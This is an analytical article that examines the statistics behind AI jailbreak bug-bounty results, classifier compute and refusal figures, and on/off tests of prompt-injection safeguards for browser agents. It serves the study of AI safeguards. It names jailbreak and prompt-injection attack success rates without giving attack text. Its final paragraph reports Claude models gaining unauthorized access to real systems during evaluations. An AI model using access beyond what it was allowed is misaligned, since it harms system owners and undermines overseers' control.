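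- The cascade's rate "matches" the exchange classifier's, in the researchers' words, but its true rate could be between a sixth of the exchange classifier's and ten times as high.

The best evidence for reading the response together with the prompt comes from pooling the three newer systems, which all do this. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their rate were the same as the last generation's, the probability of their having 8 or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities would be about 0.045. This is suggestive, but pooling the systems after seeing the results means choosing a favorable grouping.

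Detecting a true halving of the rate with 80% probability would require about 68 vulnerabilities in total. At the last generation's rate, finding that many would require about 2.4 million queries against each system, more than three times as many as any of the four received.

All these calculations also assume that queries are independent, which is doubtful. A red-teamer may refine one idea over thousands of queries, and someone who finds a weakness may be able to turn it into several reports. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from only six separate discoveries, while the 2 in the exchange system were unrelated, the probability of two or fewer would rise from 0.25 to 0.69. It would help to know how many people found each vulnerability, but Cunningham and colleagues report only the vulnerabilities.

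The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort, too. The researchers counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the program for other purposes. The classifier under test therefore partly determines whose queries are counted, and someone whose attacks rarely trigger it could be left out.

### What else changed between the systems

The four systems differed in more than their architecture:

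- **Classifier models:** The first two systems used classifiers based on Claude Haiku 3.5, with a smaller internal model for the last generation's responses. The main classifier in the other two was based on Haiku 4.5.
- **Protected models:** The last generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5.
- **Questions:** The researchers replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade and the production system.
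- **Rewards:** For those two tests, they raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones.
- **Help and access:** They also gave red-teamers practice questions with grading criteria, and stopped charging queries against a credit limit.

Some of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, in which case the later systems' low rates are more impressive than they look. Others could have lowered the rates without any improvement in the classifier. For example, the new rewards gave people less reason to submit an attack that answers six of the eight questions, which counts as a vulnerability. Unmetered access may also have led people to send more queries for each idea.

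Cunningham and colleagues address two of these problems. They use vulnerabilities per query as their main measure because the amount of red-teaming varied. They also argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because the 2025 study found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The replayed prompts support this, since safety training lowered attack success by about 2 points and the classifiers lowered it by another 13.5. But that comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how much Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 differ.

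Discovery times also partly support the researchers. Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. The production system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a system with 13 recorded times will tend to have a shorter minimum than a system with one, even if both are equally hard to break. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend more strongly than the discovery rate on how much red-teaming each system received.

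The last piece of evidence is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The two-stage cascade had passed the same test, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program later found universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools. Passing a bounty program therefore shows only that a system resisted the participants at the bounties offered.

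Researchers could test one component more cleanly by randomly assigning red-teamers to a version with or without it and not telling them which. Both groups would get the same questions, rewards and protected model, and the researchers would compare results per person rather than per query. This would remove the confounds, but the test would still need many participants because successful attacks are rare.

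### Why the saving in cost is easier to establish

The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the last generation and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. No plausible error could account for differences this large. The total depends mainly on how much compute the classifiers need and how often the probe calls the second stage, and live traffic provides plenty of data on that. If compute per escalated exchange stayed the same, the probe would have to pass on about 44% of traffic, instead of 5.5%, before the production system used as much compute as the cascade.

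The figures are also roughly consistent with one another. Switching to the newer second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange system's compute from 150 to 50. Running that classifier on 5.5% of traffic should take about 2.75, somewhat less than the reported 3.5, possibly because the exchanges that the probe passes on are longer than average.

The saving is harder to attribute to individual components. The two-stage system uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 comes from the new model and its more efficient software. The two-stage design contributes the remaining factor of 1.8, so crediting it with the whole saving would overstate its effect threefold.

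The cascade that uses a probe looked even better on the recorded attacks, where Cunningham and colleagues found that it could be more robust than the small external classifier alone while using one-hundredth of the compute. A probe that passes on 5.5% of production traffic can cut compute by at most a factor of about 18 (1/0.055) compared with running the second stage on everything, unless the exchanges it passes on are shorter than average.

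### Refusals and shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues measured the production system's refusal rate by shadow deployment. The classifier scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, but blocked nothing, and the researchers recorded what it would have refused. This lets developers test a classifier on real inputs before it affects users. They can also run two versions on the same traffic and compare them input by input, so that differences between weeks and users don't affect the comparison.

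Shadow deployment can't show how attackers would respond to being blocked. It also doesn't reveal missed attacks or separate false alarms from correct flags, because nobody has labeled the traffic. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it flagged correctly, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

The other systems' refusal rates were measured in the first week after their deployment, so they cover different traffic and a different kind of test. With a million queries per system, sampling error would be small. The cascade's 0.036% would be 360 refusals and the production system's 0.050% would be 500, a difference of nearly five standard errors. But users who are actually refused may rephrase and trigger the classifier again, which can't happen in shadow deployment, and the mix of users may also have changed.

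### Choosing the earlier figure

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But in the paper's own comparison, the rebuilt last-generation system refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop 32%. The production system also refuses more queries than either of the two systems in between.

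The 0.38% and 0.05% figures also differ in what they count:

- The first is an increase over an unguarded model's refusals, and the second is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged.
- The first is based on conversations and the second on queries. If an average conversation had five queries and no more than one refusal, 0.073% of queries would be about 0.37% of conversations, so the change of unit alone could explain most of the gap between the old system's two figures.
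- The 2025 classifiers behind the first figure covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

The compute saving also depends on the reference system. It is 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems, but about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. An earlier abstract by Cunningham and colleagues presented the two-stage cascade as the main result, with a 5.4-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.036%. The final abstract reports the production system's much larger saving and higher refusal rate.

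The 0.38% increase comes from a small sample of 5,000 conversations tested by Sharma and colleagues, so it corresponds to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that the increase was not statistically significant, but later used the same figure as the starting point for the 87% drop.

The increase in refusals may well have been real. The announcement refers to error bars calculated separately for each system. With that method, 19 extra refusals would not be significant if the unguarded model already refused about 0.8% of conversations or more. But the researchers appear to have used the same 5,000 conversations for both systems, which would allow a paired test. If the classifiers only added refusals and the model's own answers stayed the same, all 19 changes would be in one direction, and an exact paired test would give a p-value far below 0.001. The paired result would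 be non-significant only if about 94 or more conversations changed verdict, including many that were refused only when the classifiers were off. This could happen if the model's own refusals vary a lot between runs.

An increase of 19 in 5,000 is an uncertain reference figure, whether or not it is significant. Treating the 19 as a simple count gives a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.59%.

### Safeguards on and off

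AI companies also test whole sets of safeguards by turning them on and off. Many such tests concern prompt injection, in which outsiders try to control an AI agent through instructions hidden in material it reads. Companies publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. This is good evidence that the safeguards together make a large difference in that test, but it doesn't show which of them is responsible.

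An earlier Anthropic test of its Claude for Chrome browser extension comes closer to isolating a change, because it compares two sets of safeguards on the same models. Anthropic gives these attack success rates, each based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts:

| Protected model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
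| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards lowered the rate by about 3 points for the two Sonnet models but by only 0.4 points for Opus 4.5, a drop that chance could easily explain. A safeguard's measured value can therefore depend on which model it protects, so developers need to repeat the test when they change the model. The improved safeguards made a clear difference for all four models.

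Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, VentureBeat reports, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would be almost certain after 25 attempts, so the 78.6% figure suggests that some cases are much harder than others.

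A test can also become too easy to show what a safeguard adds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If a model reaches zero without safeguards, turning them on can't improve the score, even if they would stop attacks that the test doesn't include. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

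In a narrower comparison in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. To measure one classifier the same way, a company would need to turn off only that classifier and let attackers adapt to the system without it.

Such tests need tight isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet.
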